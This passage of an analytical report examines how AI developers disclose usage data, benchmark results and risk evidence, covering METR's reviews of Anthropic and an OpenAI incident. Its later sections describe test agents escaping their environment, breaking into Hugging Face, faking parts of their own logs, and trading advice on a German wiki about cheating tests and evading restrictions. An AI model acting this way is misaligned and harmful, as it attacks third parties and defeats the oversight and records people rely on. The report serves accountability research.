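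Cleaning the data can also remove evidence of misuse. Before outside researchers used Anthropic's tool for *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 249,834 conversations, Anthropic removed those that broke its usage policies. Removing these conversations, which made up less than 5%, would hardly affect an average but could exclude much of the misuse.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

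A company can also decide not to publish a study. In December 2025, WIRED reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left, partly because the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. One was Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote *How People Use ChatGPT* and now works at METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. OpenAI replied that it had hired its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and had since expanded the scope of its economic research.

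Both accounts could be true, since a company can publish more studies while holding back the unwelcome ones. OpenAI has released some unflattering findings, including its estimates of how many users are in distress. It also reported that most ChatGPT use is unrelated to work, which is an odd choice for a company that sells software to businesses.

Outsiders can't settle the matter from what OpenAI published. They would need the abandoned drafts, and perhaps the proposals that managers turned down. Researchers could count the missing antidepressant trials because the FDA had a list of them, but no such list exists for a company's studies of its own users. The departures do suggest that unpublished results may exist, and in Dye's model outsiders judge a company's silence more harshly when they think it is more likely to have information. But outsiders can't tell from the departures what the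 results were or whether the research was any good.

### What the AI Observatory can and cannot correct

In August 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions launched the AI Observatory, which gathers conversations that users agreed to share. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* quotes one of the Observatory's leaders, Anka Reuel of Stanford, on the companies' reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it". This is slightly too strong, because the web analytics firm Similarweb makes its own estimates of how many people use ChatGPT, which DataReportal's *Digital 2026* describes as somewhat lower than OpenAI's. But traffic estimates can't show what people talk about.

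The Observatory combines 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets. They come from 5,000 users and 52 models, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and date from 2023 to 2025. Because the researchers have the text, they can try different companies' methods on the same conversations. Applying Anthropic's work-focused filter reportedly removed 48% of the material. If so, a topic that made up 10% of the remaining conversations and none of the removed ones would be only about 5% of the total. Anthropic has a reason to filter when it studies jobs, but the result is misleading when quoted as a share of everything people do with AI.

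The Observatory's sample has its own problems, which are at least as serious. The conversations come from seven research projects that found their users in different ways, so they aren't a random sample, and statistical adjustment can't make those users a cross-section of the public. The sample is reasonably large for measuring common uses. If it were random, a topic with a 10% share would have a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points.

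People who know that researchers will read their chats may also keep quiet about a drinking problem or an affair. *ShareChat* (2025) lists this kind of observer bias as a weakness of datasets collected with users' prior consent. It instead uses conversations that people had already made public, but people probably share funny and impressive conversations more often than dull ones.

Coverage can also be very uneven. One release of ShareChat had 94,086 ChatGPT conversations and only 911 from Claude, according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026). The Observatory has an average of about 470 conversations per model, spread over up to three years, so it provides little evidence about rare failures in any one model. Its data also end in 2025, before the current models were released.

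Anthropic's figures are therefore still the better evidence of the mix of topics on Claude.ai in a given month. The Observatory is more useful for checking how a label or filter affects the results, which readers of a company report can't do. Testing the same filter on a random sample of a company's traffic would be better still, but that needs the company's cooperation.

### How the Transparency Index scored usage data

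*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average total fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Companies averaged 29% on usage data, one of the weakest areas, and also disclosed little about training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release.

The overall scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses, averaged 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. So the companies with the most popular chatbots were mostly in the middle or at the bottom. Anthropic disclosed nearly everything OpenAI did, and more.

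This spread fits the theory that companies disclose more when buyers ask them to. A bank choosing a model can demand documents before it signs a contract, which someone using a free chatbot can't do. But IBM may also find it easier to be open because it has fewer consumer conversations to explain.

The fall in the average is weaker evidence than it seems, because Wan and colleagues changed many of the questions in 2025, adding several on usage data, and scored some companies for the first time. Companies that prepared their own reports for the Index scored considerably higher, so part of a score reflects willingness to prepare a report. The Index and the Observatory aren't fully independent, because Shayne Longpre of MIT co-led the Observatory and co-wrote the Index.

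A high score also doesn't mean that a company's figures are right. The Index gives credit for disclosure, even if nobody outside the company can recalculate the percentage it disclosed. Wan and colleagues finished scoring before October 2025, so they could not count Google's ATLAS report or OpenAI's downloadable data. Counting them would probably raise the scores for usage data somewhat, but neither release lets an outsider read a sample of the conversations and check the labels.

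## Internal test results and outside reviews of them

Test scores should be easier to check than usage figures, since anyone can test a released model. But a developer chooses which tests to run before release, how often to repeat them and which scores to publish, so readers may see only one result out of many. A few developers have let outside reviewers see more. The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026 and spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data. Anthropic then kept most of the evidence METR had found most informative out of the published assessment.

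### How choosing the best result inflates a score

Suppose a model answers 70% of medical questions correctly, and its developer tests it on 200 questions drawn at random. The score will vary by chance, falling between 67% and 73% about two-thirds of the time. If the developer repeats the test with new questions and publishes only the best score, the model will seem to have improved even though it hasn't changed.

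| Number of runs | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% |
| 3 | 72.7% |
| 10 | 75.0% |
| 27 | 76.5% |

The standard deviation of a single run is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. The best of ten runs is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations, or about 5 points, above the true value. A reader can subtract those 5 points, much as Milgrom's skeptical buyer corrects for missing results, but only if they know that there were ten runs.

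Developers also choose the conditions of a test. If a model has a 20% chance of breaking into a practice computer on each independent attempt, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Both figures are accurate, but a company selling a security tool would probably prefer to publish 89%, while a company arguing that its model is safe would probably prefer 20%.

None of this requires dishonesty. Developers train many versions of a model and have good reasons to compare them, and someone has to decide how many attempts are realistic. But outsiders seldom learn how many versions or settings the developer tried.

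### What "The Leaderboard Illusion" measured

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which visitors ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. It converts the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could privately test many unreleased versions there and then release the one they liked best. Meta tested 27 private versions in the months before it released Llama 4.

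To see how much luck mattered, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 17 points apart. This gap is small, since it means the higher-scoring copy would win about 52% of the votes between them, but several other models can rank between the two on a crowded leaderboard.

The winner's advantage comes partly from luck and partly from real differences between versions. Suppose a developer tests 27 versions whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, and luck shifts each score with a standard deviation of 10 points. The top-scoring version would score about 36 points above the average version, with about 25 points from real differences and 11 from luck. Fresh votes after release would remove the 11 points due to luck. The other 25 would remain, but they might only show that this version best suited the Arena's voters.

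Meta's launch of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 showed how large that second effect can be. Meta advertised a second-place rating for the model, but the rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when it joined the leaderboard.

The paper also reported that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 downloadable models together had received about 30%. In one experiment, training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on a test that resembled the Arena.

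LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, disputed the paper's simulations and some of its figures. It said that any developer could submit versions for testing, that a developer who submitted more versions wasn't treating the others unfairly, and that it published ratings only for models the public could use. The paper had proposed a limit on private versions and a ban on withdrawing scores. LMArena saw no sense in showing scores for models the public couldn't use, but agreed to change how it chose which models to show visitors. After the Maverick episode, it also revised its rules on what developers may submit.

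Those changes made it harder to advertise one model with another's rating, but did not show readers how many versions a developer had tried. LMArena has since become a company, and in September 2025 it began selling evaluations to the developers it ranks, which gives it a commercial reason not to annoy them. The critics also had interests, since several worked at Cohere, whose models were on the leaderboard.

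The Arena's operator held a record of every private test, but when a developer runs tests on its own computers, only the developer has a record of them.

### METR's review of the February risk report

In its published risk reports, Anthropic describes what its models can do and argues how dangerous they are. An outside reviewer can read such a report alongside evidence that Anthropic leaves out of it. In March 2026, for example, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly.

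In a less favorable review on May 8, METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. People worry about automated research because a model that does most of the work on its successor could make AI advance faster than anyone can make it safe.

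Much of the problem was a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and its own earlier research had shown that people answer such questions poorly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In a survey of 20 people, each answer accounts for 5 percentage points. Even if all 20 had said no, up to about 15% of a larger staff might say yes, by the rule of three.

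METR also thought Anthropic's argument had a gap because it concentrated on full automation, since AI could speed up research a good deal, and add to the danger, long before it could do the work alone.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report.

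The February report had no redactions for METR to assess, but that is a poor measure of how much Anthropic withheld. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the survey. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave that evidence out.

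Outsiders had the same difficulty with a later survey, which suggested that Anthropic's Mythos model had made employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to publish the survey question and how long respondents spent answering it, or to admit that the survey didn't mean much.

### Two versions of the August report

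Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, covered events up to July 15. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing Anthropic's board, could have requested an outside review but had not. METR reviewed the report anyway as part of its longer study of the company, with access to both the public version and a private one.

The two versions differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared them:

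- In the public version, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".
- In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR used the figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

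The public sentence was true, since Anthropic's best guess was below 2 and the company leaned toward an even lower figure. But "not yet by a factor of 2" is equally true of 1.2 and 1.97, and the public version left out the company's doubt about whether the figure was above or below 2. Journalists had only the public version to work from, and Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) told investors that the company did not yet believe its work was moving twice as fast.

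The difference mattered because the report was meant to show how close the models were to being dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the early warning threshold by then.

This is a clear but mild case of selective disclosure, and it became known because a reviewer had seen both versions. Anthropic could have redacted the comparison, since it had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's review. Instead, it let METR publish the comparison nearly three months after the public version came out.

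### The October assessment

METR released a second document the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August 12 to October 29, METR had studied whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of any speedup was due to AI.

Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access. METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from different stages of training, figures on computing power and headcount, and forecasts for a future model. It also learned when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's employees, which may be long before the public hears of the model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team did the work of about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. However, Anthropic could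 decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor got a chance to use the unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one, and its team was not unanimous.

Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. For example, if it rose by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after, the acceleration would be 1.9.

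| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) |
| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark index, other ways of analyzing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Benchmark index, with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or assumptions about how hard the tasks are. Brinsa notes that METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

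METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic was working at twice its old rate, it would have been working at about 1.2 times that rate without AI's contribution. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but much less certain about the 80%. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Faster individual work may not speed up research by the same amount, because an employee can write an experiment in an hour and still wait a week for the computers to run it.

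### What METR saw but could not describe

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, the company wanted to keep its confidential information from speeding up other AI developers. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. As Bot Mutiny summarizes the table, the evidence METR could not describe included:

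- key intermediate measures;
- estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning how far better methods, as opposed to more computing power, had improved the models;
- details of bottlenecks that might slow the research, and of forecasts.

The last item probably matters most to a government, because whether research keeps accelerating depends on what could slow it down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists the absence of any observed bottleneck among the central conclusions and regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Readers therefore know roughly what METR concluded about bottlenecks but can't check how it reached that conclusion.

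METR also disclosed that it had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but that Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. It also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Laffont and Tirole counted future jobs among the favors an industry could offer its regulators.

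### Whether to take METR's word

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he said the details were redacted because they had commercial value and because rival labs could learn from them how to speed up. Both reasons are plausible and hard to separate. If the evidence revealed a way to double the speed of AI research, publishing it might worsen the danger METR was studying, and Anthropic would also lose its lead.

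One defense of the arrangement is that a competent reviewer saw the evidence and reported what it meant. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and it had shown in May that it would criticize Anthropic in public. Its finding was also inconvenient for the company. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower progress during the period METR was studying. But the company was preparing to go public, and investors may have been pleased to hear that its models were improving twice as fast.

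The arrangement also tells readers more than they would learn if the developer said nothing. METR disclosed that the evidence existed, what subjects it covered and that METR's conclusions depended on it. Anthropic could withhold the contents, but unlike the companies Dye describes, it could not leave readers unsure whether it had any evidence to withhold.

The objection is that the public has to accept METR's judgment on a question whose answer depended heavily on judgment. METR wrote that readers must rely on it "much more than would be ideal". In the benchmark analyses, a reader who uses only the published evidence could defend an acceleration of anything from 1.1 to 2.9, while one who trusts METR will settle on about 2. An acceleration of 1.1 would be unremarkable. Mowshowitz infers that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR cautioned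 that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that AI safety lacks the kind of settled rules, such as those about what counts as a profit, that let people accept a financial auditor's word about accounts they can't see. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, about a month before the assessment ended. Companies seldom make structured claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore thought that it was too early to rely on verification and that standards couldn't develop while outsiders had to trust judgments they couldn't examine.

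This seems the better argument where the methods are new. The FDA's reviewers could correct the record on antidepressants partly because each trial had an outcome measure fixed in advance. METR had no such measure for research acceleration, and the people most able to challenge its method work mostly for other AI companies, from which Anthropic was withholding the evidence. A second reviewer with the same access would help without disclosing anything to competitors. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the full report.

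### The terms on which METR works

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. METR's *Updates* records that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Companies can't threaten its budget, but METR depends on them for access, and they can decline to invite it back.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how this affects its work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored them. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation very hard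 to stop.

The four companies had no right to approve the report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could have left without the public being told, until it approved what METR would disclose about it. They could also remove or anonymize non-public information, and METR mentioned these redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made small changes for accuracy.

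METR also acknowledged that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main question. Such omissions are often just careful editing, but METR made these decisions while hoping to work with the same companies again.

The right to leave silently is the most troubling of these terms. All four named companies stayed to the end, but if a fifth had disliked what METR found and withdrawn, readers could not have distinguished it from a company that had never joined. Silent withdrawal would therefore restore the excuse in Dye's model.

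The terms had improved in one respect by the October assessment. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It no longer had to judge whether a redaction was important enough to mention.

### The September letter

In September 2026, after a wave of public alarm about AI, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would welcome outside evaluators with employee-level access. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, responded on September 18 with a letter listing conditions. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

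The conditions reported in The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) are stricter than the terms METR had accepted. METR had begun its work at Anthropic a month before the letter, so the comparison below shows how much practice had to change to meet the conditions, not a broken promise.

| Condition in the letter | METR's October assessment |
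|---|---|
| The same access to systems, data and tools as the company's own assessors | Broad access to data, but Anthropic could decline requests |
| Freedom to publish results | METR controlled its conclusions, but Anthropic could redact the evidence |
| No retaliation | METR noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access |
| Evaluators with different perspectives and specialties | One team |

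The letter also asked for evaluators to be able to reach a company's board. That would have let METR go to Anthropic's board, rather than the managers it was assessing, when the company dropped the check on its computing power. Evaluators have an interest in asking for more access, but most of these conditions would be ordinary for a financial auditor.

Anthropic replied in part on October 15 with *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company. Anthropic said it preferred giving evaluators access to publishing the information because some safety information would help people with bad intentions and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. METR's assessment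 came out three weeks later with redactions, so the public did not get the same access to the evidence as METR.

### Levels of access

"Access" can mean anything from an afternoon with a chatbot to months inside a company. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, tried to make the word more precise. They separated what an evaluator can do with a model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how long the work can take. From these they built three levels:

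| Level | Use of the model | Information about the model | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send questions and read the answers ("black-box") | Minimal | A minor update, or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Also see some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words ("grey-box") | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Full access, including retraining the model to see what it can do ("white-box") | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

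The levels are meant to specify the "appropriate" access that developers should give evaluators under a European code of practice, which doesn't define the term. Practice has lagged behind them. Two evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. That may be too little time to find out whether a low score reflects the model or a fault in the test. The longest assessments that Charnock and colleagues describe take more than 20 working days.

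Giving evaluators more access requires staff to supervise them and makes it easier to steal or reverse-engineer a model. Evaluators who work for several companies could also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. That risk applies to METR, which has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so Anthropic has some reason for caution. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and confidentiality agreements, as companies in other industries do.

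METR's October assessment doesn't fit any of the three levels. METR had more time than most evaluators get and a great deal of information, but no access to the unreleased models. That was enough for its question, since one can measure how fast scores are rising without using the model. The scale also covers only what an evaluator can see, so an evaluator at AL3 could still be unable to publish the evidence.

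Even the deepest of these reviews dealt little with how Claude treats ordinary users. METR examined sabotage, automated research and misalignment because it was set up to study those dangers. An evaluator studying how often the pharmacy's chatbot gives bad advice, and to whom, would need conversation logs more than training data, and would have to protect the privacy of the people in those logs.

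## Incident records and who may examine them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had logs of what the agents did, and Hugging Face had logs of what happened to its own systems. Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. OpenAI had much fuller records, but it didn't discover that its own agents were responsible until four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI then let three outside researchers read part of the record, but declined to release the logs when members of Congress asked for them.

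### Who learned what, and when

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, with some of the usual safeguards switched off so that OpenAI could measure the models' full abilities. Most dates below come from OpenAI's August 26 technical report.

| Date (2026) | Who learned something | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | A team inside OpenAI | An agent was exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission |
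| June 27 | OpenAI's on-call staff | Agents in a test were communicating through an internal system |
| July 5 | OpenAI's incident responders | Someone or something had gained administrator-level control of that system |
| By July 16 | Hugging Face, then the public | An intruder had broken into Hugging Face |
| July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The intruder was probably OpenAI's agents |
| July 21 | The public | OpenAI's models were responsible |
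| July 29 | Three outside researchers | They began reading the agents' transcripts |
| August 26 | The public | About 1,200 agents had communicated, and about 700 had joined the attack |
| September 4 | The public | Agents had also taken over a German website in the spring |

On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI received another internal alert on July 19 but did not link it to Hugging Face at first. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and warned the company to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its records. The two companies identified the culprit by combining their evidence.

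Hugging Face didn't need OpenAI's permission to publish its own account of the attack, and it released a technical report on July 29, four weeks before OpenAI's. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found Hugging Face's report a few pages shorter but more technical, with lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's report was almost all text and left out the exact prompt OpenAI had given the agents.

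### Why OpenAI missed its own warnings

OpenAI had three chances to stop the agents before the break-in. An internal team noticed some of the behavior in May. After the June 27 alert, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. After the July 5 alert, responders took the affected system offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found. They reported one of these to the software's maker on July 6. The tests resumed on July 7, and the break-in began four days later.

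OpenAI says the significance of the agents' communication was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". So the logs recorded the behavior and some employees had seen it, but the people with the authority to halt the tests didn't understand what it meant. The responders seem to have treated it as a software fault, which it partly was, rather than as a sign of how the models would behave if they got another chance.

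OpenAI already had a system that checks models' reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it had concentrated on employees' use of coding agents rather than research tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI built the current system after learning what to look for, so the claim is weaker evidence of how the system would handle an incident OpenAI hadn't anticipated.

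Like the sycophantic ChatGPT update, this weakens the claim that exclusive records give a company better knowledge. On July 17, OpenAI could have sincerely said that it knew of no attack by its models on another company, although its servers held a detailed record of one. A rule that punishes companies only for hiding what they know would have had no effect that day, and might even reward a company for not examining its records.

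But because OpenAI held the logs, it alone could find out what had happened. Once its staff knew what to look for, they could reconstruct events to the minute, back to a first stray file in April. Hugging Face could see only what had reached its own systems, so it would not have learned about the warnings of June 27 and July 5 from its records.

### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI invited two employees of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to study the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms:

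- Time: six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between July 29 and August 16. The original plan was for two days.
- Period: June 26 to July 13, as defined by OpenAI. Nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later.
- Questions: seven, on matters such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for one of these, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behavior.
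- Evidence: about 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they had no access to the unreleased model that was mainly responsible.
- Money: no payment, but free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis.
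- Publication: the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

The agreed scope left out whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behavior arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI investigated properly. It also left out the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure on July 19.

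OpenAI's redactions were fairly limited. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 of them in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise.

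A footnote is more troubling. In it, METR says that it depends on good working relationships with companies and knew its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It says both concerns "impacted judgment calls" as it drafted the report and settled the redactions with OpenAI. METR stands by its substantive conclusions and deserves credit for an admission few investigators would volunteer, but readers can't tell which sentences would have been different without these concerns.

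METR's concern was partly for the public, since a report that scares other companies into silence could leave everyone less informed. But METR also benefits from being invited back. Both motives favor gentler wording, so even the investigators would find it hard to say how much each contributed. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency keeps quiet only in return for a favor, such as a future job, whereas here the company needs to offer only the chance to do the same work again.

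### How more data changed the findings

On the first visit, the investigators received about 80 transcripts, and then about 200 more when they asked for a broader set. OpenAI had chosen the combined set of about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much the set missed, the investigators took 100 random messages that the agents had sent and checked whether it included the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the matching transcript for only three of those.

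Three of the 15 messages were traced, or 20%, but with so few messages the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages, traced 25% of them, and estimated the true share at roughly 30%. The investigators had therefore been working with less than a third of the relevant activity for two of their three visits.

On August 3 the investigators proposed a fuller set of data, but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gap in their report. OpenAI at first chose that option because assembling everything would take too long. After the investigators noted the gap again in a second draft, OpenAI collected a larger set and invited them back. This time it selected 1,196 transcripts with a simple search that the investigators could understand and check. When the investigators repeated their test on the final collection, they could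 link 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in it.

The extra data changed the results. METR did not learn until its third visit that agents had successfully faked small parts of their own records, in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases it found were experiments and easy to recognize, but it could not rule out others. In this incident, the agents were trying to tamper with the logs of their own conduct, whereas people usually worry that the company will do so.

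The investigators could not have read all 1,300 transcripts in their six days on site. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If each had been only a million tokens long, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed 50 hours to read one and more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Others tended to side with the agent whose transcript they were reading, so METR worried that its report might make the agents in the incident seem less deceptive than they were. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis but wasn't confident that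 it would have caught one. It also ran several searches whose results nobody had time to read properly. The investigators had nearly all the relevant transcripts but knew only part of what was in them.

### Praise for the access and criticism of its limits

METR said that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigations of this kind. OpenAI brought in METR's team during its own inquiry, when many companies would have let only their lawyers see the evidence. OpenAI's staff answered questions during a very busy period, and the company attested that the transcripts were unredacted. It also gave the team more computing capacity on request.

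Others were much less impressed. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford said the terms ruled out a genuinely independent investigation. He compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage is already gone and the investigators have days to read thousands of pages of logs. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said the evaluators want to keep their access, which is "entirely at OpenAI's discretion". He would have sent in dozens of people from organizations that aren't cultivating a relationship with the company, for as long as they needed.

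Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to OpenAI that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for publishing the logs. He also objected to the dates, which left out the agents' communication in May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems on July 19.

The praise seems fair for the evidence within the chosen period. The investigators tested whether their data were complete, told OpenAI that they weren't, and got better data. Wildeford's comparison is too harsh on this point, because much of the evidence was still there. The criticism is stronger on who set the period and the questions. Air crash investigators can decide for themselves to look at an airline's earlier flights. METR had listed "whether this was a broader pattern" among the things an inquiry of this kind should examine, and then accepted an agreement that excluded it.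 In another of METR's footnotes, OpenAI researchers said that the models had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May, which hints at a broader pattern.

A serious drawback of Casar's alternative is that publishing the logs in full could help the next attacker, because they contain working methods for breaking into computer systems and details of other companies' security. An official investigator with the power to demand the records and read them in private would avoid this risk, and could return without an invitation.

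### What turned up on public websites

On September 4, nine days after METR's report came out, Reuters made an earlier episode public in Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who heads the safety nonprofit Nightingale, had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German site for programmers. The agents had used its pages to trade advice on cheating in tests and avoiding restrictions. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

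According to Willison's timeline, the posts began on May 24, and a moderator noticed them on June 2 and started cleaning up what looked like spam. About 13,000 edits followed in the week from June 16. The activity stopped on June 22, apart from a short burst in early July. As with Hugging Face, somebody outside OpenAI saw the effects first and had no way of knowing the cause.

The researchers had strong circumstantial evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. About half the accounts had names that suggested a connection to the company, and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Server logs also showed visits by OpenAI employees. Based on the timing of these visits and the sudden end of the activity, the researchers concluded that OpenAI had probably found out about the agents and shut them down.

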